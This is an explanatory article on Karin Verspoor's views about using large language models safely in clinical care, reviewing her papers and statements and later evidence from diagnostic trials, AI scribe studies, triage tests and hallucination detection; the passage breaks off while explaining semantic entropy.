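# Karin Verspoor on the safe use of language models in clinical care

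## Who is Karin Verspoor, and what does she ask of language models in medicine?

Karin Verspoor is a computer scientist who studies how software can extract usable information from medical writing, both research papers and clinicians' notes about their patients. She is Dean of the School of Computing Technologies at RMIT University in Melbourne. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, she has also commented publicly on whether large language models are safe to use in clinical care. A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions and write prose. In 2023 and 2024, Verspoor thought such models could help medicine but were not ready for general use on patients. Much of what she asks of them comes from her earlier work on medical text.

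### From linguistics to hospital records

Verspoor came to medicine from the study of language. She took a double major in computer science and cognitive sciences at Rice University in Houston, then a master's degree and a doctorate in cognitive science and natural language at the University of Edinburgh. She is a computational linguist by training, according to *Professor Karin Verspoor*, her staff page at AIMedTech, a medical technology research centre where she has been deputy director.

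She worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and at American start-ups. She also held posts at the University of Colorado School of Medicine and at NICTA, then Australia's national research centre for information technology, where she was scientific director for health and life sciences. According to RMIT University's *Karin Verspoor*, she joined the University of Melbourne as an associate professor in March 2014, became a full professor there in January 2017 and became dean at RMIT in February 2021. RMIT University's *People*, the school's current staff page, still lists her as dean. She has been a director of BioGrid Australia, which links health data for research, since August 2016. She also co-founded the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, a national collective of universities, companies and health services, and leads its Victorian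 node.

### What changed when models began to write

For most of Verspoor's career, the task in clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) was to find information in text. Clinical NLP is the computer analysis of human language in patient records. An electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's notes, results and prescriptions, holds some information in structured fields, such as a blood pressure reading or a drug code. Much of the rest is free text. A typical system before 2022 marked parts of a note, such as drugs, diagnoses and sentences that mention smoking.

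Researchers divided this work into small standard problems. Named entity recognition finds the words that name a drug or a disease. Entity linking connects different wordings, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", to one entry in a medical vocabulary. Natural language inference checks whether one statement follows from another. Some of these problems had a clinical purpose from the start, such as finding patients who qualify for a trial.

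Such a system could miss or mislabel a diagnosis, but it normally attached its labels to particular words in the note, which a clinician could check. Each system did one job. Developers built and scored these tools on narrow datasets, and many did well there without meeting clinicians' needs.

Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, define generative AI as any computer system that can generate text, images or other content, often in response to a typed request. They contrast it with older models for specific classification or prediction tasks. A single language model can extract facts from a clinical note, summarise the note and answer medical questions. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (2026) presents these as uses that could relieve overburdened health systems, particularly in South Asia.

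Models that compose new sentences can do more than extraction tools, but they can also write things that appear nowhere in the record. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning output that sounds plausible but is false or irrelevant. An extraction tool may overlook a patient's allergy, but a model drafting the note may add an allergy the patient never had, in prose as fluent as the rest.

### Her position

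Verspoor expects AI to benefit health care. Her slides for the MEDINFO medical informatics congress in Sydney, *AI for healthcare* (Verspoor, July 2023), began with two pages of opportunities, from automated documentation and patient monitoring to measuring tumour growth. She ended by calling AI a friend whom people must get to know better to build trust. A slide in between was headed "AI is not yet medical grade". She and her co-authors call an AI tool "medical grade" when it has enough evidence behind it to be fit for use on patients; no regulator awards the label. In RMIT University's *Are we ready for Dr ChatGPT?* (September 2024), she repeated the "not yet" and called the use of generative AI as a "Dr ChatGPT" dangerous, particularly where commercial systems had no specific training in clinical knowledge. She also accepted that language technology can work well when developers adapt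 it directly to a specific context and use.

Her conditions lie scattered over several texts, but four of them recur.

- Evaluation: someone must test a tool on the clinical question it is meant to help with and in the setting where staff will use it.
- Trustworthy sources: a model should draw on material that a clinician has reason to rely on, and general chatbots mix medical literature with anecdote from the internet.
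- Clinicians who decide: the software should provide decision support, meaning information for a decision which the clinician then makes.
- Care over privacy and bias: developers must protect the patients whose data they use, and must also make sure that the data represent marginalised groups.

The demands for protection and for representation conflict. A hospital that withholds the records of a small or vulnerable group protects the group from exposure but also leaves it out of the model. Verspoor called for "careful and new methods" to deal with this conflict and did not claim to have a complete solution.

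### The texts in order, and who wrote them

Verspoor wrote several of the relevant texts with others, so not every sentence in them can count as her personal opinion. The earliest dates from July 2022, about four months before ChatGPT's release. In *Tasks as needs*, Lederman, Lederman and Verspoor (2022) urged researchers in clinical NLP to start from what clinicians need to know for a decision, rather than treat each language task as an end in itself. Asher Lederman is the first author and Verspoor the last. She presented the paper in a webinar for AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, and used its central contrast in her own slides a year later, so it is fair to treat the argument as hers too. The paper covers clinical NLP in general and does not assess chatbots.

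In June 2023, Coiera, Verspoor and Hansen discussed ChatGPT in *We need to chat about artificial intelligence*, published in the Medical Journal of Australia. They described language models as "story tellers, not truth tellers" because, they argued, the models capture how people use language to talk about the world but have no model of the world itself. They thought that making the models larger did not fix this, although it explained their surprising range of abilities. At its first release, ChatGPT's model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it could translate between languages without explicit training for that task. They expected language models to be used in digital scribes and in tools for searching medical records. They warned that convincing text is not necessarily correct, safe or grounded in scientific evidence, and that a conversational agent's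 bad answer could delay a patient in seeking care or even trigger self-harm.

Coiera and colleagues, including Verspoor, also qualified their own criticism. They wrote that all concerns about the technology's limitations are "hostage to progress", and that it would be foolish to take the performance of 2023 as more than a marker on the way to more powerful systems. A "not yet" in Verspoor's work from 2023 or 2024 is therefore a judgement about particular models and the evidence then available, and it may not hold for later models.

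Later that month, the same three people wrote an article for The Conversation, where academics write for the general public, this time with Verspoor as first author. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished it. *AI in healthcare* (Verspoor, Hansen and Coiera, 2023) opened with AI that already worked, including image tools that detect suspicious skin lesions as well as a specialist dermatologist can. According to the original headline, not all of the AI in health care was "medical grade". The three had therefore used the label jointly about three weeks before it appeared on Verspoor's own slides.

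Her Sydney talk in July 2023 is the first of these texts that is hers alone. Verspoor gave several reasons for withholding the label: hallucinations, bias, data drift (changes in patients or medical practice after a model is trained), and doubts about whether a tool that works in one place will work in another. She also objected to scoring a tool by its average performance, which can hide poor results for some patients. She said bluntly that a person working with AI does better than a person alone, who does better than AI alone. The slides record these claims without the spoken argument, so they are good evidence of what she thought but weaker evidence of why she thought it.

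In June 2024, Nature published a commentary by Verspoor, again as sole author, on using one language model to detect another's confabulations. Confabulations are arbitrary hallucinations, so asking the same question again tends to produce a different answer.

The September 2024 statement, also hers alone, responded to a British study suggesting that 20 per cent of general practitioners were using AI for diagnosis and treatment as well as for paperwork. In her comments for RMIT University, she treated general chatbots and AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, as separate problems. She said it was unclear whether chatbots' sources could be trusted, and that chatbots had no access to health records. Scribes were clearly better than the dictation software clinicians had used for years, but they relied on text prediction, which she described as "essentially educated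 guesses", and a study of scribes in real clinics had already documented confabulations and errors. She wanted research on how scribes affect patients' experience and clinicians' behaviour, as well as on their accuracy.

The sharpest statements are Verspoor's own warning about "Dr ChatGPT" and her flat claim that AI technologies are not yet medical grade. She shares the "story tellers" description and a set of demands on the Australian government with Coiera and Hansen.

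### The Alliance and national policy

Those demands came out of the work of the Alliance, which published a roadmap for AI in Australian health care in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Coiera and colleagues report that the roadmap drew on feedback from 152 organisations and individuals and contained 24 recommendations across eight priority areas. Respondents put patient safety and ethical use first. Privacy and data security were also major concerns, and respondents wanted national leadership, sound governance, a better-trained workforce and a real role for consumers in setting the agenda. Verspoor's own conditions clearly overlap with these priorities, particularly on safety and privacy.

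The 2023 journal article was partly an appeal to act on this roadmap. Verspoor had co-founded the body behind the roadmap, which matters when weighing that appeal. Coiera and colleagues complained that Australia had no national framework for an AI-ready workforce, overall safety regulation, industry development or targeted research funding. Existing regulation concentrated on AI inside clinical devices and mostly avoided general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. They also argued for "algorithmic sovereignty", the ability to produce or modify AI within Australia. Their commercial argument was that the country should not export its clinical data and buy back the resulting models. They also argued on clinical grounds that AI needs adjustment to fit local practice and a diverse population, and that without local skills the health system would have to pay others to do this.

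The Alliance followed up in late 2023 with a national policy roadmap addressed to government. In September 2024 the federal health department opened a consultation on whether existing health law suited AI, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, consulted separately on its own rules. In 2025 the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency, issued guidance for clinicians on using AI.

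### Her work since 2024

Verspoor's latest known statement on language models in the clinic dates from September 2024. It concerns the systems of that year and does not establish her view of the models that hospitals can buy at the end of 2026. She has continued to work on AI. In January she discussed its use in academic research on Times Higher Education's podcast *Campus Talks* (2026), and the projects she supervises at RMIT include one from May 2025 on reasoning agents for clinical decision-making.

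Two research papers from 2026 show Verspoor's recent interests. One, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Verspoor wrote with ten colleagues, examines what happens when the experts who supply the correct answers for a test disagree. The team compared recent models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and performance was measured by F1, a score that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. On the 50 images where the five had split three to two, Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.75 and the radiologists 0.72. On the 345 images where all five agreed, the model scored 0.76 and the radiologists 0.98. The apparent equality therefore came from the doubtful cases. The paper warns about how to read test results, but does not judge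 in general whether today's models are fit for clinical use.

In the other paper, *A Framework for Transparent Reporting of Data Quality Analysis*, Wassell, Butler-Henderson and Verspoor (2026) link poor and poorly documented data to clinicians' distrust of AI. They propose that anyone who checks a dataset should report at which stage they checked it and who had handled the data by then. They developed the scheme on 57,570 injury records from Australian occupational health clinics. For example, an organisation may require its clinicians to record which side of the body an injury affects, which makes the field look reliable, but checking each clinician's entries can show that some never fill it in and others enter the same side for every patient.

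## Why does she want clinicians to keep the decision?

Verspoor wants clinicians to keep the decision partly because tools meant to replace their judgement had already failed. Researchers spent decades building software to read patient records, but hospitals used very little of it. In *Tasks as needs* (2022), Lederman and colleagues, including Verspoor, argued that this was because too many tools were designed to replace a clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. In 2023 Verspoor applied this argument to newer AI and added a stronger claim, that a clinician working alone does better than AI working alone. Trials since then give some support to the argument about design, but diagnostic tests have mostly contradicted the stronger claim.

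### Why hospitals left the software unused

Clinical NLP research goes back to the 1960s. The few tools that hospitals adopted mostly did simple tasks, such as picking out a disease that a note explicitly mentions, or a family history of one. Far more systems tried to recommend treatment, predict what would happen to a patient or audit clinicians' work, and hospitals never used most of them. Other researchers had blamed poor data, biased models, unrealistic evaluations and awkward software. Lederman and colleagues accepted that these were all problems but thought that what the systems were designed to do mattered more.

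Lederman and colleagues argued that clinicians make good decisions by using rules of thumb and deliberately ignoring details that do not matter, because conditions on a ward change and nobody can calculate many of the uncertainties. They called the usual software design "task as decision". It goes straight from patient data to a prediction or recommendation, on the assumption that a computer with more information, and more power to combine it, should decide better than a clinician. Their alternative, "task as need", starts from a decision that a clinician has to make and uses software to find the facts for it.

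Lederman and colleagues drew on a principle that Charles Friedman proposed in 2009 as the "Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics": a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. Despite its name, it describes the field's purpose and has no mathematical proof. Lederman and colleagues inferred that a tool designed to outperform an unassisted person violates the theorem.

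Lederman and colleagues' main example of failure was IBM's Watson Health. IBM announced the platform in 2011, invested at least $5 billion in health AI and declared more than 50 partnerships with health care providers, nearly all of which produced no useful clinical result. At a German hospital, an AI agent was given what the researchers who studied it called "medical cocompetence" with physicians, which meant that it acted autonomously as well as supporting their work. The physicians would not accept this. Lederman and colleagues also counted one of Verspoor's own systems as a failure. In 2021, Liu, Capurro, Nguyen and Verspoor used clinical notes to predict a patient's diagnosis-related group, a category that hospitals use for payment. A year later, the system still had no practical use.

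Hospitals turned down the tools in these cases, but the cases support the explanation unevenly. Watson gave clinicians information they could already find easily, and it connected badly with electronic health records. A tool that only gathered evidence could have failed for the same reasons. Verspoor's payment system made no clinical decisions. The German case fits best, since the physicians objected to the agent's autonomy itself. Yet Reis and colleagues, who published that case study in 2020, drew a different lesson in its title, that the hospital could have saved the project by addressing users' resistance. Doctors' refusal to use a tool is also weak evidence about whether it would have left patients worse off.

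### Discharging a heart-failure patient

Lederman and colleagues used one decision to explain their alternative, whether to send a heart-failure patient home. They started from two existing systems. Topaz and colleagues had searched notes for phrases such as "skips medicines" and "excessive fluid intake", and combined them into a measure of how badly patients managed their illness. Navathe and colleagues had looked for drug abuse, unstable housing and poor social support. Both teams used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome, to model which patients would return to hospital.

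Lederman and colleagues thought the facts were worth finding but objected to how the models used them. The models left out other causes of readmission, including nurse staffing, medication problems and the coordination of care after discharge, some of which may not appear in a patient's data at all. They also produced a single number or a recommendation, which gave the clinician no way to add what the model had missed.

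Suppose that a woman with heart failure has been on a ward for eight days and four people in the emergency department need a bed. A "task as decision" tool reads her notes and gives a 30 per cent probability of readmission. Her doctor cannot tell whether that figure reflects her missed tablets or the fact that she lives alone. With a "task as need" tool, the doctor first chooses the factors that matter for this decision and a group of patients to compare her with. The software then searches the notes for each factor. It might find that her breathing has improved, that her daughter visits most days, that there is no sign of infection and that she has twice refused her medicine. It lists three points for discharge and one against, and the doctor decides. The doctor can overrule the tally because of something missing from the notes, such as the daughter going overseas tomorrow.

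The paper sketched a tally for a rehabilitation hospital, and Lederman and colleagues said that clinicians would have to help design any real version. They chose a tally because earlier research had found simple counts fast and effective in complex clinical situations, but they would have allowed weights or even a predictive model using the same facts. A plain tally gives a refused medicine the same weight as a missed visit, and a fact that the software overlooks will distort the count. But the clinician can check each item against the note, which is hard to do with a bare probability.

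Lederman and colleagues took the same approach to the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a complex model reached its answer. They supported work on explanation but suggested that people could avoid much of the problem by giving the software a smaller task. If the software only lists findings, the doctor can supply the reasoning and doesn't need an explanation for a decision made by the software.

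### From extraction tools to generative models

Verspoor reused the discharge example in her July 2023 talk in Sydney. One diagram led from clinical data through a series of language tasks to a discharge decision by an AI tool. In the other, separate tools reported on the course of the patient's symptoms, support at home, eating, adverse drug reactions and signs of infection, and a clinician decided. She put the ranking "Human + AI > Human > AI" beside Friedman's theorem.

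Generative models make it harder to separate presenting evidence from recommending a decision, because the same chatbot can list the evidence about a discharge or recommend sending the patient home, depending on what the doctor types. The hospital therefore has to set that limit when it sets up the tool. The argument about black boxes is also somewhat weaker for these models, because they may hallucinate some of the facts they list.

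Verspoor, Hansen and Coiera (2023) made a more modest claim than the ranking, writing that a tool's benefits and risks depend on precisely how the clinician and the tool work together. On that view, some combinations could turn out badly. The Australian Medical Association (AMA) took a firmer line on who should be in charge. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, its then president, Steve Robson, called for AI to be a safe co-pilot that "never takes over the controls", according to the AMA's *AI has great 'co-pilot' potential, but doctors remain in the driver's seat*. The AMA represents doctors, whose role is at stake, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

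### Does the ranking hold?

Friedman compared a person who has help with the same person who has none, but he did not compare either with the software alone. Suppose a doctor scores 70 on a test, and 80 with a model's help. Friedman's theorem holds whether the model alone would score 60 or 95. If the model scores 60, the doctor and the model do better together than either does alone. If it scores 95, the doctor lowers the score. The 2022 inference does not follow, because a tool can outperform an unassisted doctor and still help that doctor. "Human > AI" is a separate claim that only experiments can settle.

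Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested all three parts of the ranking in one experiment. In late 2023 they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference tools, and the rest had only the usual tools. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final answer and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers refined, scored 92 per cent.

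In that trial, the model did better than the doctors, and giving it to them made no measurable difference, so neither part of Verspoor's ranking held. The trial used only six cases, though, and *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. Doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. Goh and colleagues proposed explanations of this kind but did not test them.

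A second trial, run from the same three American institutions, had a better result for doctors with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open questions about managing the patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored more than six percentage points higher than those with conventional resources. This supports "Human + AI > Human" for decisions about what to do next, which are closer to the discharge example than diagnosis is.

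#### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Written cases give a model a large advantage because somebody has already collected the relevant facts. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft removed part of that advantage by turning 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises that began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and released only the information they requested. It made up plausible results for tests that the published case did not include.

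Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis and another objects to expensive tests. Using OpenAI's o3, the system diagnosed 80 per cent of cases correctly at an estimated cost of about $2,400 each. The 21 generalist physicians averaged 20 per cent at $2,963. On its own, o3 reached 79 per cent at $7,850 a case, so the panel mainly reduced costs in this configuration.

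Nori and colleagues artificially handicapped the physicians by asking them not to use search engines or other outside sources. The version published in Science on 22 October 2026 partly corrected this. On the complex cases, physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them, while MAI-DxO scored 83 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The gap between the physicians' scores fits Friedman's theorem, with a textbook as the information resource. The researchers also added 325 cases that were more typical, taken from emergency department records. The system scored 80.3 per cent on these and the physicians 46.8, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

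"Human > AI" is wrong for individual generalists on exercises like these. But Microsoft did not test specialist teams, who would normally take over many of the complex cases. The 304 journal cases also included no healthy patients, so the test could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. The published comparison set doctors against the system and did not test whether doctors would do better with its help. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. That study will also compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

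Another team had already used real emergency cases from the same hospital to grade diagnoses that OpenAI's o1 model made at three points between a patient's arrival and admission, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes. The model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This lead is smaller than Microsoft's, but the cases were closer to ordinary practice.

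#### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The best test of clinicians and AI working together comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that sends the notes to GPT-4o each time a clinician finishes an important part of the record. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open. Clinicians make every final decision, but a red alert interrupts them and they must acknowledge it before going on.

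The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study. Because the physicians judged only the written records, better notes may account for part of the improvement.

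The tool's history supports what Verspoor, Hansen and Coiera had written about clinicians and AI working together. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button for advice. They did so in only about 60 per cent of visits, and often ignored correct advice. Penda then tried checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and did not want to take it back. Clinicians also began to ignore alerts because there were too many. The later version reduced errors only after Penda had dealt with the timing and number of alerts, and the reduction grew when managers actively encouraged staff to use the tool.

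*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, which tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without the tool and saw 9,691 enrolled patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged case by case. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients with AI support and 2.0 per cent without, according to ReachMD, a medical education outlet. The difference was not statistically significant, although clinicians with the tool kept better records and made better treatment plans.

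Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a small benefit. Detecting a modest improvement in such clinics would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. The evidence from Penda supports "Human + AI > Human" for the quality of decisions, but a benefit to patients' health has not yet been shown. Neither Penda study had a group in which the model decided alone, so neither can show that the clinician was necessary.

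### What the clinician adds

The best reply in support of Verspoor is that diagnostic exercises leave out much of a clinician's work. Goh and colleagues warned against using their own trial to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts before GPT-4 received them, and the cases had no clinical setting. This objection applies less to Microsoft's system, which had to request the facts. But its specific questions received answers that fitted the rest of the case, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question.

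There is also some evidence that models are weaker before the diagnosis is settled. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Rao and colleagues tested recent models on several stages of clinical reasoning. They found the models accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The o1 results from Boston are a reason not to read too much into this, since that model's graded attempts began at triage, when information was scarcest.

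A stronger argument is that the record can lack relevant context, as in the discharge example. None of these diagnostic comparisons covered whether a patient had anyone at home or whether another patient needed the bed more, so they don't weaken the case for involving a clinician in decisions of that kind. But the case for relying on an unaided generalist to name the disease from the available findings is now poor.

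A defender of her position can also argue that a person has to answer for a decision that harms a patient. This argument would hold even if the model were always the better diagnostician, so no one can refute it with accuracy scores. It is a reason to give a clinician the final say, but not to expect that the clinician's changes will improve the answer. A doctor who regularly overrules a more accurate model is accountable for more mistakes. AI Consult's red alert is one workable compromise, because clinicians must read the objection before they continue but can still reject it.

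## What evidence should a hospital have before it uses a language model?

Penda Health had to run AI Consult in its own clinics to learn when it should interrupt clinicians. Verspoor and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence in a 2023 article for The Conversation about what a "medical grade" tool would need. They wanted results that hold up in a new place and under real working conditions. They wrote that a tool built on a New York hospital's historical data should be carefully trialled with live patient data in Broome, a remote town in north-western Australia, before anyone there trusts it. Randomised controlled trials, which use chance to decide who gets the tool, would be the gold standard. They also wanted clinicians to learn how to judge whether a tool is ready for routine care, and hospitals to keep monitoring tools after installing them.

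A tool trained in New York can pick up local habits, such as which tests doctors order or which abbreviations they use. Its advice may also depend on the local health system. Advice to see a specialist tomorrow is reasonable in Manhattan but may not be in Broome, which is well over 1,500 kilometres from the big hospitals in Perth. Testing the tool on old records cannot reveal such problems, because nobody in those records acted on its advice.

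In her Sydney talk a month later, Verspoor added data drift, a similar problem that arises in one place over time. A tool that worked last year can become less accurate, although nobody has altered it, because the hospital changes its record system, a new drug replaces an old one or a new virus arrives. The supplier of a commercial language model may also change the model itself, so *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to test a locked version. Either kind of change can make an old test result out of date, which is why Verspoor and her co-authors wanted monitoring as well as a trial.

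Verspoor and colleagues also complained that tests of medical AI were too narrow. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, later found a similar problem in 247 studies published up to January 2025. Of these, 58 per cent measured accuracy, two studies measured privacy protection and none measured security. The review counted what researchers had reported, so it does not show that the models were insecure.

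### AI scribes

Verspoor applied the same standard to AI scribes in a September 2024 statement for RMIT University, saying there was "insufficient evidence" of how well they worked in real clinics. A tool that relies on text prediction can fill a gap in a note with plausible text that nobody said. She cited errors reported in an article in the journal NEJM Catalyst.

She did not name the article, but it was almost certainly by Tierney, Gayre and colleagues (2024), *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation*. It described the first ten weeks of using an AI scribe at the Permanente Medical Group in northern California, where 3,442 physicians used it in as many as 303,266 visits. In one note, the scribe recorded a prostate examination as done when the doctor had only talked about scheduling it. In another, it turned a mention of problems with a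 patient's hands, feet and mouth into a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease. The American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* repeats both examples.

The article was more favourable overall than Verspoor's remark suggests. Its assessors gave 35 AI-generated transcripts an average of 48 points out of 50 and found few hallucinations, according to Kaiser Permanente, the health system the group belongs to. But 35 is a very small sample for a tool in such wide use. Even if none had contained a serious error, the true rate of such errors could plausibly have been as high as one note in 12.

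Better evidence came a year after her statement. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles to use one of two commercial scribes or to write notes as usual. The scribes were Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla. Over two months, Nabla cut the time per note by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. Physicians with either scribe reported somewhat less burnout and a lighter workload, although the researchers wanted larger trials to confirm this.

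The control group shows why Verspoor was right to ask for randomisation. Average time per note fell by 41 seconds among Nabla's users and by 18 seconds among doctors who had no scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. A before-and-after comparison of Nabla's users would have overstated the scribe's effect as 41 seconds instead of about 23. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted the effect.

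The trial provides less evidence about accuracy. Physicians said in a survey that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. But doctors can only report the errors they notice. A study led by the US Veterans Health Administration assessed notes directly. According to NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Some recordings had accented speakers, background noise or people talking through masks. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

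Clinicians wrote consistently better notes than AI scribes, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). In a case of acute back pain, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes' notes averaged 20.3, The Hospitalist reports. These scores are for drafts, which a doctor would normally correct, and the researchers recommended using scribes only for drafts. The time a scribe saves therefore depends partly on how carefully doctors read its drafts. If a hospital measures only the time saved, a scribe could appear efficient because doctors are reading its drafts carelessly.

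Verspoor also wanted to know how scribes affect patients, and there is less evidence about that. Fewer than 10 per cent of patients in the UCLA trial declined the technology. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction in a single medical group.

Training has been modest too. The Permanente Medical Group gave staff a one-hour webinar and had trainers available at 21 locations. That may be enough to teach staff to use a scribe, but Verspoor and her co-authors wanted clinicians to be able to judge the evidence for a tool.

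### Testing the model with the people who use it

A model's score can also fall sharply when a person has to describe the problem to it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about an illness at home. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

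When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the output included at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. When participants conversed with the models, the output included one in only 66 to 73 per cent, and participants' final answers included one less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a model. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, no better than the control group.

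The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out necessary details. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions, mostly wrong ones, and participants were poor at picking out the right one. Some of the advice was erratic. When two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

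Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models usually reached the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

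The participants were members of the public acting out a scenario, and the models date from 2024. A nurse knows better than most patients which symptoms to mention, so a hospital cannot assume the figures apply to its staff. The figures are still good evidence that a supplier's exam scores, or its trials on simulated patients, cannot replace testing a tool with the people who will use it.

#### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

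The second test from 2026 examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public on 7 January. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions at Mount Sinai in New York. They tested each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52 per cent), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

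That figure comes from only two conditions, each described with and without test results. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other condition was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the tool missed none of 128.

The researchers also checked when the tool displayed a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. It appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results.

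In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, including Verspoor's 2023 co-author Enrico Coiera, examined how much the 52 per cent depended on the test. They gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models. In the original format, which required a single-letter answer and banned questions, the models missed the emergency 17 per cent of the time. This rose to 50 per cent when the message was worded as a patient would write it and the models could answer freely. With the same message and a required single-letter answer, it was 21 per cent.

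Every free-text "miss" had been scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the models' advice was typically to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, blood sugar was high. A clinician who audited a sample rated 20 of 23 answers safe and doubted that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency.

So 52 per cent is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss a real emergency. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product or its banner, and the banner's erratic behaviour remains a serious finding. Their results also extend Verspoor's point about settings, since changing the answer format alone changed a model's score. A hospital should test a tool with the same screens, prompts and follow-up questions that its staff will have.

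### Can another model do the checking?

Human checking is slow and expensive, so developers want a language model to do some of it. Verspoor assessed one such method, semantic entropy, in her 2024 commentary for *Nature*. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch confabulations, which tend to vary from one answer to the next (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

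The software asks a model the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "once a day" and "every 24 hours" count as the same answer. In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the software calculates

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups. A high H means that the answers disagree.

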